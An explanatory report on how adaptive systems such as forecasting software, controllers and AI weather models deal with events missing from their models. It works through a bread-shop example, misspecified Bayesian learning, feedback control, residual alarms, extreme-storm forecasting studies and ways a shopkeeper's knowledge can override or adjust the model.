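# Events outside the model: how adaptive systems can use information they have no variable for

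## What does it mean for an event to lie outside a model?

An adaptive system is a machine or program that adjusts its estimates or behaviour as data arrive. Examples include autopilots, industrial controllers, self-driving cars and the software that restocks shops. Each works from a *model*, which consists of the variables it uses to describe its situation and the rules that relate them. The list of variables usually stays the same while the system runs. A flood or a strike can change the outcome of a decision even though nothing in the model represents it, and people nearby may know it is coming. Control engineers, statisticians, decision theorists and logicians have worked on this problem, mostly under different names.

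For example, a small bread shop uses software that predicts the next day's sales each evening and sends an order to the bakery. One evening, the shopkeeper sees a storm coming and expects that hardly anyone will walk to the shop the next day. The software still orders the usual amount, because its only data are the shop's past sales.

A *variable* is a quantity that can differ from one day to the next, such as yesterday's sales. A *parameter* is a number that sets how strongly one variable bears on another. One simple version of the shop's model would be

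$$\hat{y}_t = \theta_1\, y_{t-1} + \theta_2\, y_{t-7}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction for day $t$, $y_{t-1}$ is the previous day's sales, $y_{t-7}$ is the sales on the same weekday a week earlier, and the two $\theta$s are parameters. Learning, for this software, means finding better values for the $\theta$s.

Engineers mean much the same thing by adaptive control. Dumont and Huzmezan, in *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, centre their definition on "a fixed-structure controller with adjustable parameters". One standard adjustment rule in their tutorial, recursive least squares, looks like this:

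$$\hat\theta(t+1) = \hat\theta(t) + K(t+1)\,\big[\,y(t+1) - x^{T}(t+1)\,\hat\theta(t)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the list of variables and $x^{T}\hat\theta$ is the prediction. The term in brackets is the *residual*, the difference between the prediction and what happened, and $K$ sets how far one residual moves the parameters. The designer also picks a forgetting factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, which gives older errors less weight. At $\lambda = 0.9$, an error from a week ago has a little under half the weight of today's. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the parameters follow a change faster, but it also makes the estimates wander even when nothing has changed. Changing $\lambda$ does not change which variables are in $x$.

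More ambitious designs loosen this only somewhat. Mario Trapp, in Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022), describes systems in which one part does the job while another monitors it and reconfigures it as it runs. A robot's path planner might switch between several algorithms, each with its own settings for maximum speed or minimum distance. But Trapp writes that where safety is at stake, engineers usually restrict the reconfiguring part to choices they defined in advance.

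### Four versions of the same shop

"The model doesn't include the storm" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies. We can distinguish them by imagining the shop with four different pieces of software.

In the first shop, the storm is *measured*. A weather feed supplies tomorrow's forecast wind speed, and a parameter links wind to sales, so the storm lies inside the model. The shopkeeper has little to add unless the feed is wrong.

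In the second the storm is *represented but unmeasured*. The model has a variable for storms, but the feed is down, or the owners never paid for one. The software can still average over the possibilities:

$$P(\text{sales}) = P(\text{sales}\mid\text{storm})\,P(\text{storm}) + P(\text{sales}\mid\text{no storm})\,P(\text{no storm})$$

The resulting prediction is vague, but the model has a variable for what the shopkeeper can see. If she has a way to type "storm", the software can raise $P(\text{storm})$ to nearly 1 and use ordinary probability theory to update its prediction.

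In the third case, the storm is *present only as unexplained noise*. The model has no weather variable, but the shop has traded through several storms, and its records show that sales fell short of the prediction on those days. Statisticians usually write such a model as $y = x^{T}\theta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is whatever the listed variables leave unexplained. Past storms have widened the spread of $\varepsilon$, so the software allows for bad days, but it makes the same allowance every day, whatever the weather. The shopkeeper's report can't be entered, because $\varepsilon$ is what remains after the calculation rather than an input to it.

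Noise in this sense depends on the model's variables as much as on the world. Suppose a model describes a pendulum by its angle alone. Two pendulums at the same angle may be swinging in opposite directions, so the next angle looks random. If the model also includes the speed and direction of the swing, the randomness disappears.

In the fourth shop, the storm is *absent altogether* from the model. The shop may have opened in May and never traded through a storm. Or this storm may do its damage in a way that the sales record has never reflected, by flooding the road from the bakery. The model assumes that all bread ordered is delivered, so even $\varepsilon$ doesn't account for the event. The software may give a day without bread a probability of practically zero, but nobody ever considered that possibility and judged it unlikely. Decision theorists use *unawareness* to mean having no concept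 of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely.

The shop from the start of the section has only its record of past sales. If that record covers any storms, their effects appear in it as noise; otherwise storms don't appear at all. Either way, a storm is an *unmodelled event*, one that affects the outcome of a decision but has no variable in the model. The shopkeeper is an *observer*, a person who can see the event and can either tell the system about it or change what the system does. Anything she tells the system about the storm is an *out-of-model input*, information about an unmodelled event from outside the system's own sensors and variables.

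### New values and missing variables

An unmodelled event is different from an extreme one, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that the shop's software has a wind-speed variable, that the strongest wind in its record is 60 km/h, and that tomorrow's forecast is 110 km/h. Only the value is new. The model will extend whatever pattern it found in gentler weather, perhaps badly, since customers who put up with a stiff breeze may all stay home in a gale. But a programmer can guard against this with one line of code that raises an alarm when an input falls outside the range of past inputs.

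No such check works when the variable is missing. The day before the storm, the software's inputs are yesterday's sales and last week's sales, and both are within their usual range. The model's first evidence of the storm will be tomorrow's forecast error, which will come after the bread has been stocked.

An event outside the model can still affect one of the model's variables, but in a misleading way. People often stock up before a storm, so today's sales may be unusually high. A model that treats a jump in sales as a sign of rising demand will then order extra bread for the day of the storm, when customers stay home.

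### Why no list of variables is complete

The shop could easily add a weather variable, but its model would still have no variable for bus strikes, roadworks, or a supermarket giving away bread.

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give practical reasons why the designers of self-driving cars and delivery robots can't foresee everything. Somebody may invent a new kind of object after the robot has shipped. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Robots end up in places their developers never studied. Ordinary events combine in more ways than any testing tool can check, and attackers look for situations the developers didn't prepare for. A bigger budget would help with some of these problems, but not with things that don't exist yet.

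In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a decision as a choice among acts, where each act attaches a consequence to every possible state of the world. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The problem fits in a small table with two states, good and rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage says, the table needs four states.

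That answer always works, but each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so twenty questions produce more than a million. A person who followed the method to the end would have to choose one policy for the rest of their life, with every contingency worked out in advance. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought it beyond human power even for planning a picnic. People therefore work in what he called *small worlds*, problems cut down until a full analysis is feasible. He could give no complete rule for how to cut them down. He believed it might be a matter of judgment and experience, though he also thought people largely agree about it in practice.

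Later in the book, Savage defines a small world in terms of a grand world, whose states settle every detail. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states. In the shop's small world, "demand is low tomorrow" covers stormy days, public holidays and days when customers don't want bread. A small-world consequence also groups together different possibilities. Savage's character Jones, who is choosing a car, treats "own the convertible" as one outcome, although its value depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

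One might hope that a bad cut would show itself as some inconsistency in the resulting decisions. Savage's own mathematics says otherwise. A small world can satisfy all his postulates of rational choice and still lead to the wrong probabilities. If $g$ and $h$ are two consequences, with $h$ the better one, the probability that a person's choices reveal for a small-world event $B$ is

$$Q(B) = \frac{E(h-g \mid B)}{E(h-g)}\;P(B)$$

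where $P$ is the probability in the grand world and $E$ is an expected value. The two agree only if the advantage of $h$ over $g$ is worth as much, on average, when $B$ happens as it is overall. Put some invented numbers on Jones. Say that $B$ is the warm holiday, that its chance is one in five, and that a convertible is worth five times as much to him if the holiday comes off. Offer him bets that pay in convertibles, and his choices will be perfectly consistent. They will also imply a probability of 5/9 for the holiday. So a model can pass every internal test of coherence with something important missing.

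In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy described a similar difficulty in writing common sense down as logical rules that a program could reason from. The rule that a rowboat can carry people across a river, for example, holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

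McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-person boat. The usual computer representation has three variables, the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so 331 is the start and 000 is the goal. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream. When told there is no bridge, the solver suggests a helicopter. When shown the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, but the three variables can't represent them.

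McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to a conclusion. Under this rule, we assume that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If we add the fact that the boat has a leak, the conclusion no longer follows. The rule makes it possible to reason without a complete list of exceptions. McCarthy acknowledges that it can serve as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is a conjecture in life. The shop's software depends every evening on an equivalent but unwritten conjecture, that nothing will keep tomorrow from resembling the recent past.

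McCarthy answers the proposal to give all the odd possibilities a small probability by saying that people usually settle on the normal interpretation before they list the possibilities that could be given probabilities. This observation about how people think doesn't quite settle the matter, because a designer can always reserve some probability for "something else". McCarthy himself wants his formal language to include "something wrong with the boat" as a category. But "something else" carries no information about what follows, so the shopkeeper still wouldn't know whether to order less bread or more.

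*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A fully detailed model would also have to contain Emmy and the model in her head.

This matters because standard Bayesian learning starts with a collection of hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Many of its guarantees assume *realizability*, which means that the true process behind the data is one of the hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. When no setting of a model's parameters matches that process, statisticians call the model *misspecified*. Even then, if a hypothesis starts with probability 1/8, the learner's total prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, can exceed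 that hypothesis's own by at most three bits, however much data arrives. But this guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the collection, and every hypothesis in the shop's collection is about past sales. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, probabilities may not match real frequencies, beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and attempts to identify causes may fail.

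They also raise an objection to their own argument. A small agent might hold the true laws of physics and the starting conditions in compact form, and lack only the computing power to work out what follows. This changes little for the shop, since tonight's order still leaves out a storm that follows from equations nobody has time to solve. A more serious limitation is that the argument from size proves only that *something* is missing, not that any of the missing things matter to bread. Showing that requires McCarthy's solver, who can always name another obstacle that would matter.

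### Two questions for the designer

Engineers can repair a model after it fails. Trapp's architecture has a slower outer loop for this purpose, in which people study the cases that the system couldn't handle and revise its goals and its means of adapting. Those revisions will help with the next storm, but they will come too late for tonight's order, which goes out in an hour, even though the shopkeeper is standing beside the computer.

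A designer has to decide whether the system should accept out-of-model inputs and whether it should request them. Marron and colleagues treat these as separate design problems. A system that requests help needs a way to determine which person or machine to contact and what to tell them. Accepting unrequested help requires a channel for people who act on their own initiative, such as a passer-by who has spotted danger ahead of a driverless car, or control-centre staff who want to stop it. This channel matters because a system can be in trouble while everything it measures looks normal.

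The shop's ordering system might accept information through a box where the shopkeeper can type what she knows, or through a button that changes the order. It might request information by displaying a question each evening, before the order goes out, about whether she expects anything unusual the next day.

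## What does an adaptive system do when such an event arrives?

Suppose that customers want 100 loaves on an ordinary day, and that the storm cuts this to 40 for two days. The shop's software uses *exponential smoothing*, one of the simplest forecasting rules. Each evening the rule moves the forecast part of the way towards that day's figure:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \hat y_t + \alpha\,(y_t - \hat y_t)$$

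The bracket is the residual. The designer picks the weight $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. The rule has the same form as recursive least squares with a single parameter and a constant $K$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the storm produces these figures:

| Day | Forecast | Demand | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (storm) | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 2 (storm) | 82 | 40 | −42 |
| 3 | 69.4 | 100 | +30.6 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 100 | +21.4 |
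| 5 | 85.0 | 100 | +15.0 |

If the shop orders what the software forecasts, it throws away 60 loaves on day one and 42 on day two. The weather clears on day three, and the shop is about 31 loaves short. The forecast doesn't come within five loaves of normal demand until day nine.

The waste during the storm happened because nothing in the sales record pointed to a storm. The shortage afterwards happened because the rule has only one number to adjust, the ordinary level of demand, and 30% of every residual goes into that number whatever caused the residual. The storm therefore counts as a change in ordinary demand, even though ordinary demand stayed the same.

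Exponential smoothing gives the best forecasts available when demand drifts by small random steps and daily noise partly hides the drift. Under those conditions, a share $\alpha$ of each surprise will last and the rest will pass. A storm that removes 60% of sales for two days and has no lasting effect fits neither the drift nor the noise.

The waste and the shortage are also the same size. The forecast starts at 100 and eventually returns to 100, so its daily adjustments must sum to zero. Each adjustment is 0.3 times a residual, so the residuals must also sum to zero. The shop wastes 102 loaves during the storm and falls 102 short after it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both totals rise to 114, and the shortage lasts for weeks. With $\alpha = 0.9$, both fall to 66, but nearly all of the shortage comes on day three, and the forecast follows every ordinary fluctuation for the rest of the year.

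The table assumes that the shop knows how many loaves customers wanted even when the shelf was empty, but many tills record only sales. On day three, a shop with such a till would stock 69 loaves, sell all 69 and record a residual of zero, so its forecast would not change. Shops usually order a little more than they expect to sell, so the forecast does recover, but slowly. With a 10% margin, it grows by 3% a day, and the shop sells out on each of the ten days after the storm.

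### What a better learner would conclude

A full Bayesian learner is less crude than this rule, but its model can also leave out storms, even when its long record includes many of them. Suppose demand varies around 100 loaves on nine days in ten and around 40 on the remaining days, when there are storms, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. In the learner's model, demand always follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 around a fixed average $\theta$, which the learner has to find. No value of $\theta$ produces a distribution with two humps, so the model is misspecified.

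The learner starts with a probability for each value of $\theta$ and multiplies it, day after day, by the probability which that value gave to the day's sales. What matters in the long run is a quantity called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(\theta) = E_g\!\left[\log \frac{g(y)}{p(y;\theta)}\right]$$

Here $g$ is the true distribution of sales, $p(y;\theta)$ is the model's, and the average runs over the true one. The divergence measures how much less probability the model gives to real days than the true process does, on a logarithmic scale. After $n$ days, the odds between two values of $\theta$ have typically changed by a factor of

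$$\exp\big(n\,[D(\theta_2) - D(\theta_1)]\big)$$

in favour of $\theta_1$. Even a small difference in divergence therefore becomes overwhelming.

In this example the divergence is smallest at $\theta = 94$, the average over stormy and ordinary days together. It is 0.18 per day higher at 100. After 400 days, the odds in favour of 94 over 100 are typically around $10^{31}$ to one, even though 100 is the correct average for nine days in ten and 94 isn't correct for either kind of day.

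Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved the general result for much richer models. When the true process lies outside the model, the learner's probability concentrates around the member of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Their theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the learner starts with enough probability near that closest member, and that the model is not too complex for the amount of data. If two members tie for closest, the odds between them can fluctuate indefinitely, which is one way to produce the endlessly swinging beliefs that Demski and Garrabrant warn about.

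The learner also underestimates the error in its estimate. It calculates a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{400}$, or half a loaf, after 400 days, so it reports a 95% interval of about one loaf either side. But the number of storms varies from one stretch of 400 days to the next, so the estimate varies about twice as much as the model predicts, and the "95%" interval would contain 94 only about two times in three. The model's forecasts are even less accurate, giving a demand of 40 loaves or fewer a chance of about three in a hundred million when it happens one day in twenty.

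More data won't help, because the learner's interval will keep shrinking around the same 94. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) points out that a poor starting belief matters less as data accumulate, while an error in the model generally stays.

A wrong model can still produce correct answers to some questions. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner who wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the true relationship between two quantities. In the shop, 94 is the right number to multiply by 365 when negotiating a yearly flour contract, but it is a poor guide to tomorrow's order.

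Jewson reviews many of the methods statisticians have developed to limit the damage. One is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so each observation changes the learner's estimate less and the stated uncertainty stays wider. Others reduce the influence of outliers by assuming a distribution with heavier tails or replacing the likelihood with another measure of fit. In the shop, discounting outliers would bring the estimate back towards 100, which is better on ordinary days and slightly worse in storms. Jewson remarks that people generally regard outliers as a problem with the data, although they could equally come from a component the model lacks. A method that discounts outliers treats a storm day the same way as a typing error.

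### Correction without knowing the cause

Machines routinely handle events they have no variable for. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees although nothing in it represents open windows or the number of guests. It compares the measured temperature with the target and turns the heating up or down. Engineers call this *feedback control* because the controller acts on the error in the quantity it controls.

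In *feedforward control*, the controller measures a disturbance and acts before it affects the controlled quantity. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can raise the boiler's output as soon as the temperature outside drops, while the room is still warm. Marron and colleagues suggest that a driverless car could similarly use a snowstorm forecast to work out that its route will be impassable. Feedforward requires a way to measure the disturbance and a rule for its effect, so the model must already have a variable for it. Feedback can correct for a disturbance without either, but only after an error has appeared.

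The shop's smoothing rule is a feedback rule whose forecast is a running total of past residuals, each multiplied by 0.3. Engineers call this an *integrator*. Suppose that instead of a storm arriving, a supermarket opens nearby and permanently cuts demand to 40 loaves. The shop over-orders by 60 loaves, then 42, then 29, then 21. The error keeps shrinking toward zero, so the rule adapts completely to the supermarket without having a variable for it.

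The forecast does less well if the neighbourhood is emptying and demand falls by three loaves every day. It falls too, but its error settles at 10 loaves too many each day, because 30% of that error equals the daily fall. It also does poorly when demand follows a weekly pattern, with busy Saturdays and quiet Mondays, because each correction comes after demand has changed again.

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the *internal model principle*, a general account of which disturbances feedback can remove. A controller can drive the error to zero for a whole class of persistent disturbances, and keep doing so even if the equipment differs slightly from its specification, only if it contains a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that class. An integrator can hold a constant value, so it can cancel a constant disturbance. Cancelling a disturbance that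 changes at a constant rate requires two integrators, one feeding the other. Cancelling one that repeats weekly requires a mechanism that repeats every seven days, such as a memory of the past week's pattern.

The name "internal model" is a little misleading here, because the model describes how a disturbance changes over time, not what causes it. One integrator can compensate for a supermarket, a closed road or a change in fashion, as long as the effect is steady. This is why so much machinery works with so few variables. But the principle concerns the error that remains in the long run, when the disturbance persists in a known pattern. A two-day storm with no fixed date ends too soon for the principle to apply.

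Whether feedback is enough depends on how fast it is compared with the event and on whether the damage is reversible. At $\alpha = 0.3$, about half of a lasting change remains uncorrected after two days and 8% after seven. The shop wastes 200 loaves in total because of the supermarket, which is tolerable for a permanent change. In the storm, the correction is only half complete when the weather clears, and from then on it causes errors of its own. As for reversibility, a room that is a degree too cold for ten minutes warms up again, but stale bread can't be made fresh, and a car that has driven into a flooded underpass may be a total loss.

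Some of this lateness comes from the ordering schedule rather than from the missing variable. If the bakery delivered every hour, the shop could start with a few loaves, notice by nine o'clock that the street was empty, and cancel the rest, all without a weather variable. Advance information is valuable because the shop orders overnight.

### Alarms from residuals

Software can also monitor its own residuals and raise an alarm when they look abnormal. A widely used method is the *cumulative-sum test*. To watch for falls in demand, the software calculates each evening

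$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} - \frac{r_t}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the day's residual, $\sigma$ is the usual size of residuals (10 loaves, say), and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary noise, often 0.5. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, which we can set at 5. On ordinary days the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A run of shortfalls adds up, even if none of them would be remarkable alone.

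On the first day of the storm, the residual is −60, so the sum jumps from 0 to 5.5 and the alarm sounds that evening. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If demand falls by 10 loaves and the software compares sales with a fixed forecast of 100, the test takes about ten days on average to detect the fall. False alarms come about once every two and a half years, assuming independent, bell-shaped noise. If we lower the threshold to 4, the test detects the same fall in about eight days but gives a false alarm roughly every eleven months.

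It matters that the comparison is with a *fixed* forecast. If the forecast adapts, a fall of 10 loaves produces residuals of −10, −7, −4.9 and so on, since each adjustment removes part of the next error. Leaving noise aside, the sum climbs only to 0.7, far below the threshold, before returning to zero, so the monitor misses the change. A designer who wants to catch slow changes has to keep a baseline that doesn't adapt.

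The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A shortfall of 60 loaves could come from a two-day storm, a till that stopped recording at midday, or a supermarket that opened that morning. In all three cases $S_t$ is 5.5. But the right forecast after the storm's first day is 40 for one more day, after the broken till it is 100, and after the supermarket's opening it is 40 from then on.

More elaborate tests have the same limitation. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a test that compares the standard Bayesian answer with an alternative designed to predict well. In a seismic example, the two answers were almost identical when the model used the correct sensor positions. When it used the wrong positions, the answers differed substantially, and the standard one was over-confident about the ground near the sensors. A gap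 between the two answers is good evidence that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't identify the sensor positions as the cause.

An alarm can be useful even if its cause is unknown. Marron and colleagues suggest giving machines general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". On a factory floor, they note, this could mean stopping immediately. The bread shop has no equally cautious option, because ordering less is right during a storm but wrong after the till breaks. Its software could at least respond to the alarm by asking the shopkeeper what happened.

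But the alarm can't sound on the evening before the storm, because the sum depends only on past residuals. By the time the sum reaches 5.5, the first 60 loaves have gone to waste.

Some errors never reach the monitor. If the till records only sales, the residual on day three is zero, even though the shop could have sold 31 more loaves.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models have variables for pressure and wind, so a violent storm isn't an unmodelled event for them, though it may lie far outside the range of their data. Researchers can test how a model handles such a storm by removing the strongest storms from its training data.

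Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and repeats the step to look further ahead. Their data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015.

Lower pressure at the centre of a cyclone means a stronger storm, so the researchers built one training set by deleting every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. To check whether any effect came simply from having less data, they made a second set of the same size by deleting samples at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. A third set left out strong cyclones only in the Western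 Pacific, a fourth left them out only in the North Atlantic, and a fifth was complete. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting points, and tested all 25 on forecasting 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The networks trained on the complete data forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. So did the networks trained with a random quarter of the data removed. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Their forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas Category 5 storms in this data have pressures below 970. All their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 began with the storm weakening. When the researchers started a forecast from a cyclone stronger than any in the training set, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on.

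These networks were as good as the others on everything else, including ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. Sun and colleagues stress that the networks forecast a moderate storm in place of a devastating one while "giving no signal" of the error. Checking whether inputs fell within their past range would have helped little, because a day before a cyclone passed the 988 mark, its pressure was still within range. A check on pressures worldwide could have missed the cyclone even later, because storms outside the tropics often reach such low pressures and the researchers had left those storms in the training data. Those storms didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because they draw their energy from different physical processes.

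Training on similar storms from other oceans did help. Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean forecast intensification there much better than networks trained on no strong cyclones at all. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data.

A follow-up paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examined the April 2024 flood in Dubai. About 60 mm of rain fell in twelve hours, averaged over the area around the city, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker rain, the researchers trained it further on data in which they capped rainfall at 30 mm for storms of the same type elsewhere but left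 Dubai's own record unchanged. Its new forecast for Dubai was just above 30 mm. GraphCast's original success had depended on examples of heavy rain elsewhere in its training data, and the researchers found no evidence that it could extrapolate from weaker storms.

Researchers disagree about how far this weakness extends. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several AI models with a leading physics-based one in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). The AI models mostly did better on average but worse on record heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

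Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair, because its AI models estimate the average of many possible futures while the physics model simulates a single one. The average is necessarily milder than the extremes among those futures. Wessel and colleagues instead compared sets of forecasts from both kinds of model for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the two AI systems.

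This is a good objection to Zhang and colleagues' ranking, but it does less to explain the cyclone result, because the networks that succeeded there differed from those that failed only in their training data, not in their design. The new heat results also don't show that a model can do without strong examples. Wessel and colleagues define a record separately for each place, month and hour, so an unprecedented temperature in one town may resemble many hot days elsewhere in the data, just as the Dubai rain resembled rain elsewhere.

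The newest results for cyclones are mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a related system, with a dedicated cyclone database added to its training, forecast intensity better than specialised regional models. That fits the removal experiment, since the improvement came with more cyclone data.

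The best evidence that a learned model can go beyond its examples comes from a model of rainfall. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on Texas data, withholding the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. They then used the opening hours of each withheld storm to generate 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. Tsao and colleagues intend the continuations as scenarios for testing flood defences, not as forecasts. They had also set StormGen to produce storms of an extreme type, so the researchers, rather than the opening hours of rain, supplied the information that these storms were extreme.

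## How can a person's information enter the calculation?

The shopkeeper can supply information the sales record lacks in several ways. She can change the order, remove the storm days from the record, change numbers inside the model, add a term for the storm to the model, or limit what the software can order. The software can also treat her report as a sensor reading. These methods differ in how much of the calculation they change and in what the software keeps after the storm.

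### Overriding the order

An *override* replaces the system's output and leaves its model unchanged. On the evening before the storm, the software recommends 100 loaves and the shopkeeper types 50. Customers want 40, so the shop throws away 10 loaves instead of 60. The next evening she types 40, and the shop wastes nothing.

But the learner still receives sales of 40 for both days, so the forecast falls as it would have without her. Shortages again total 102 loaves, unless she keeps overriding for several days after the weather clears.

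An override can also distort the data. Suppose she is too pessimistic and orders only 30 loaves on each stormy day. A till that records only sales will show 30, and the forecast for day three will fall to 64.3 instead of 69.4.

Afterwards the software has two low sales figures and no explanation for them. The shop could log overrides and the reasons for them, which might help a person reviewing the forecasts later, but the smoothing rule can't use that log. The advantage of an override is that it requires no change to the model. It works for a storm, a strike or a burst water main, on any machine whose output a person can replace.

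### Excluding the storm days

The shopkeeper can instead mark the two days as exceptional, so that the rule skips them. This amounts to setting $\alpha$ to zero for those days. The forecast stays at 100, which is correct from day three onward.

Exclusion alone increases the waste during the storm to 120 loaves, compared with 102 if she had done nothing. The software orders 100 loaves on both days because the rule no longer adjusts the order on the second day. She therefore needs both an override for the orders and an exclusion for the record. Together they reduce the total error to the 10 loaves wasted on day one.

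She can also exclude days after the fact. If she only thinks of it a week later, the software can go back to the evening before the storm and rerun the record without those two days.

She may misjudge how long the effect will last. If a new supermarket had caused the fall, skipping the low days would have kept the forecast at 100, and the shop would have wasted 60 loaves every day. Excluding the low days is right only if demand will return to its earlier level.

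If she excludes every storm, the software will have no record of how storms affect sales, and any estimate of how much sales vary will be too small. A model that has to deal with storms itself can fail if it is trained on such a record. In the cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues, networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them.

### Changing the numbers inside the model

West and Harrison (1989), in *Subjective intervention in formal models*, argued that a forecasting system includes its users as well as its model, so the model should be open to what users know about events that its existing form does not cover. They derived results that let Bayesian forecasting models take in this information formally and ahead of time.

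We can see how this works in the simplest *dynamic linear model*, which consists of two equations:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \nu_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level of ordinary demand on day $t$, which nobody observes directly. Sales $y_t$ differ from it by daily noise $\nu_t$, with variance $V$ (the square of the standard deviation). The level drifts overnight by a small random amount $\omega_t$, with variance $W$. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* explains fuller versions, which add trends, seasons and other variables.

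The software stores a best estimate of the level, $m$, and the variance of that estimate, $C$. Overnight drift raises the variance to $R_t = C_{t-1} + W$. When the day's sales arrive, the software calculates

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + A_t\,(y_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad A_t = \frac{R_t}{R_t + V}, \qquad C_t = A_t V$$

This is exponential smoothing again, with $A_t$ in place of $\alpha$. If $V$ is 100 and $W$ is about 12.9, $A_t$ settles at 0.3. But the weight on each surprise depends on how uncertain the estimate is, and a person can change that uncertainty.

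In this report, an *intervention* is a change a person makes to a model's data, parameters or stated uncertainty because of outside information. West and Harrison's *feedforward* interventions are made before the event, so the shopkeeper supplies advance information, as the outdoor thermometer did for the heating system. Suppose she expects demand to fall by 50 loaves, give or take 20. The software subtracts 50 from the estimated level and adds $20^2 = 400$ to its variance. The forecast for day one becomes 50, and $A_t$ rises from 0.3 to 0.82. When day-one sales turn out to be 40, the estimate moves most of the way from 50 to 40, and the forecast for day two is 41.8.

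Nothing in the model brings the level back up when the weather clears. Without a second intervention, the forecast for day three would be 41, much worse than the 69 it would have been if she had never intervened. So on the second evening she has to add 50 loaves, with the same uncertainty. The forecast is then 91 for day three and 98 for day four. A lasting change is easier to handle, since a single intervention before the supermarket opens moves the level to where it will stay.

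Sometimes a person knows that something will happen but not whether it will raise or lower the number being forecast. A street festival might bring crowds, or it might close the road to regular customers. The shopkeeper can then keep the estimate the same and raise only its variance. If she did this before the storm, the forecast would still be 100 for day one, but it would be 51 instead of 82 for day two.

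The same equations can handle exclusion. The software gives the storm days a weight of zero, so the estimate doesn't move, but its variance keeps growing because of the drift. The first ordinary day after a two-day gap therefore gets a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.3. This is sensible because the level may have drifted while nobody was measuring it.

After an intervention on the level, the software keeps the altered estimate and variance but doesn't record why they changed. The extra variance soon shrinks, so the weight falls from 0.82 on the first day of the storm to 0.49 on the second, and without another intervention it would continue back towards 0.3.

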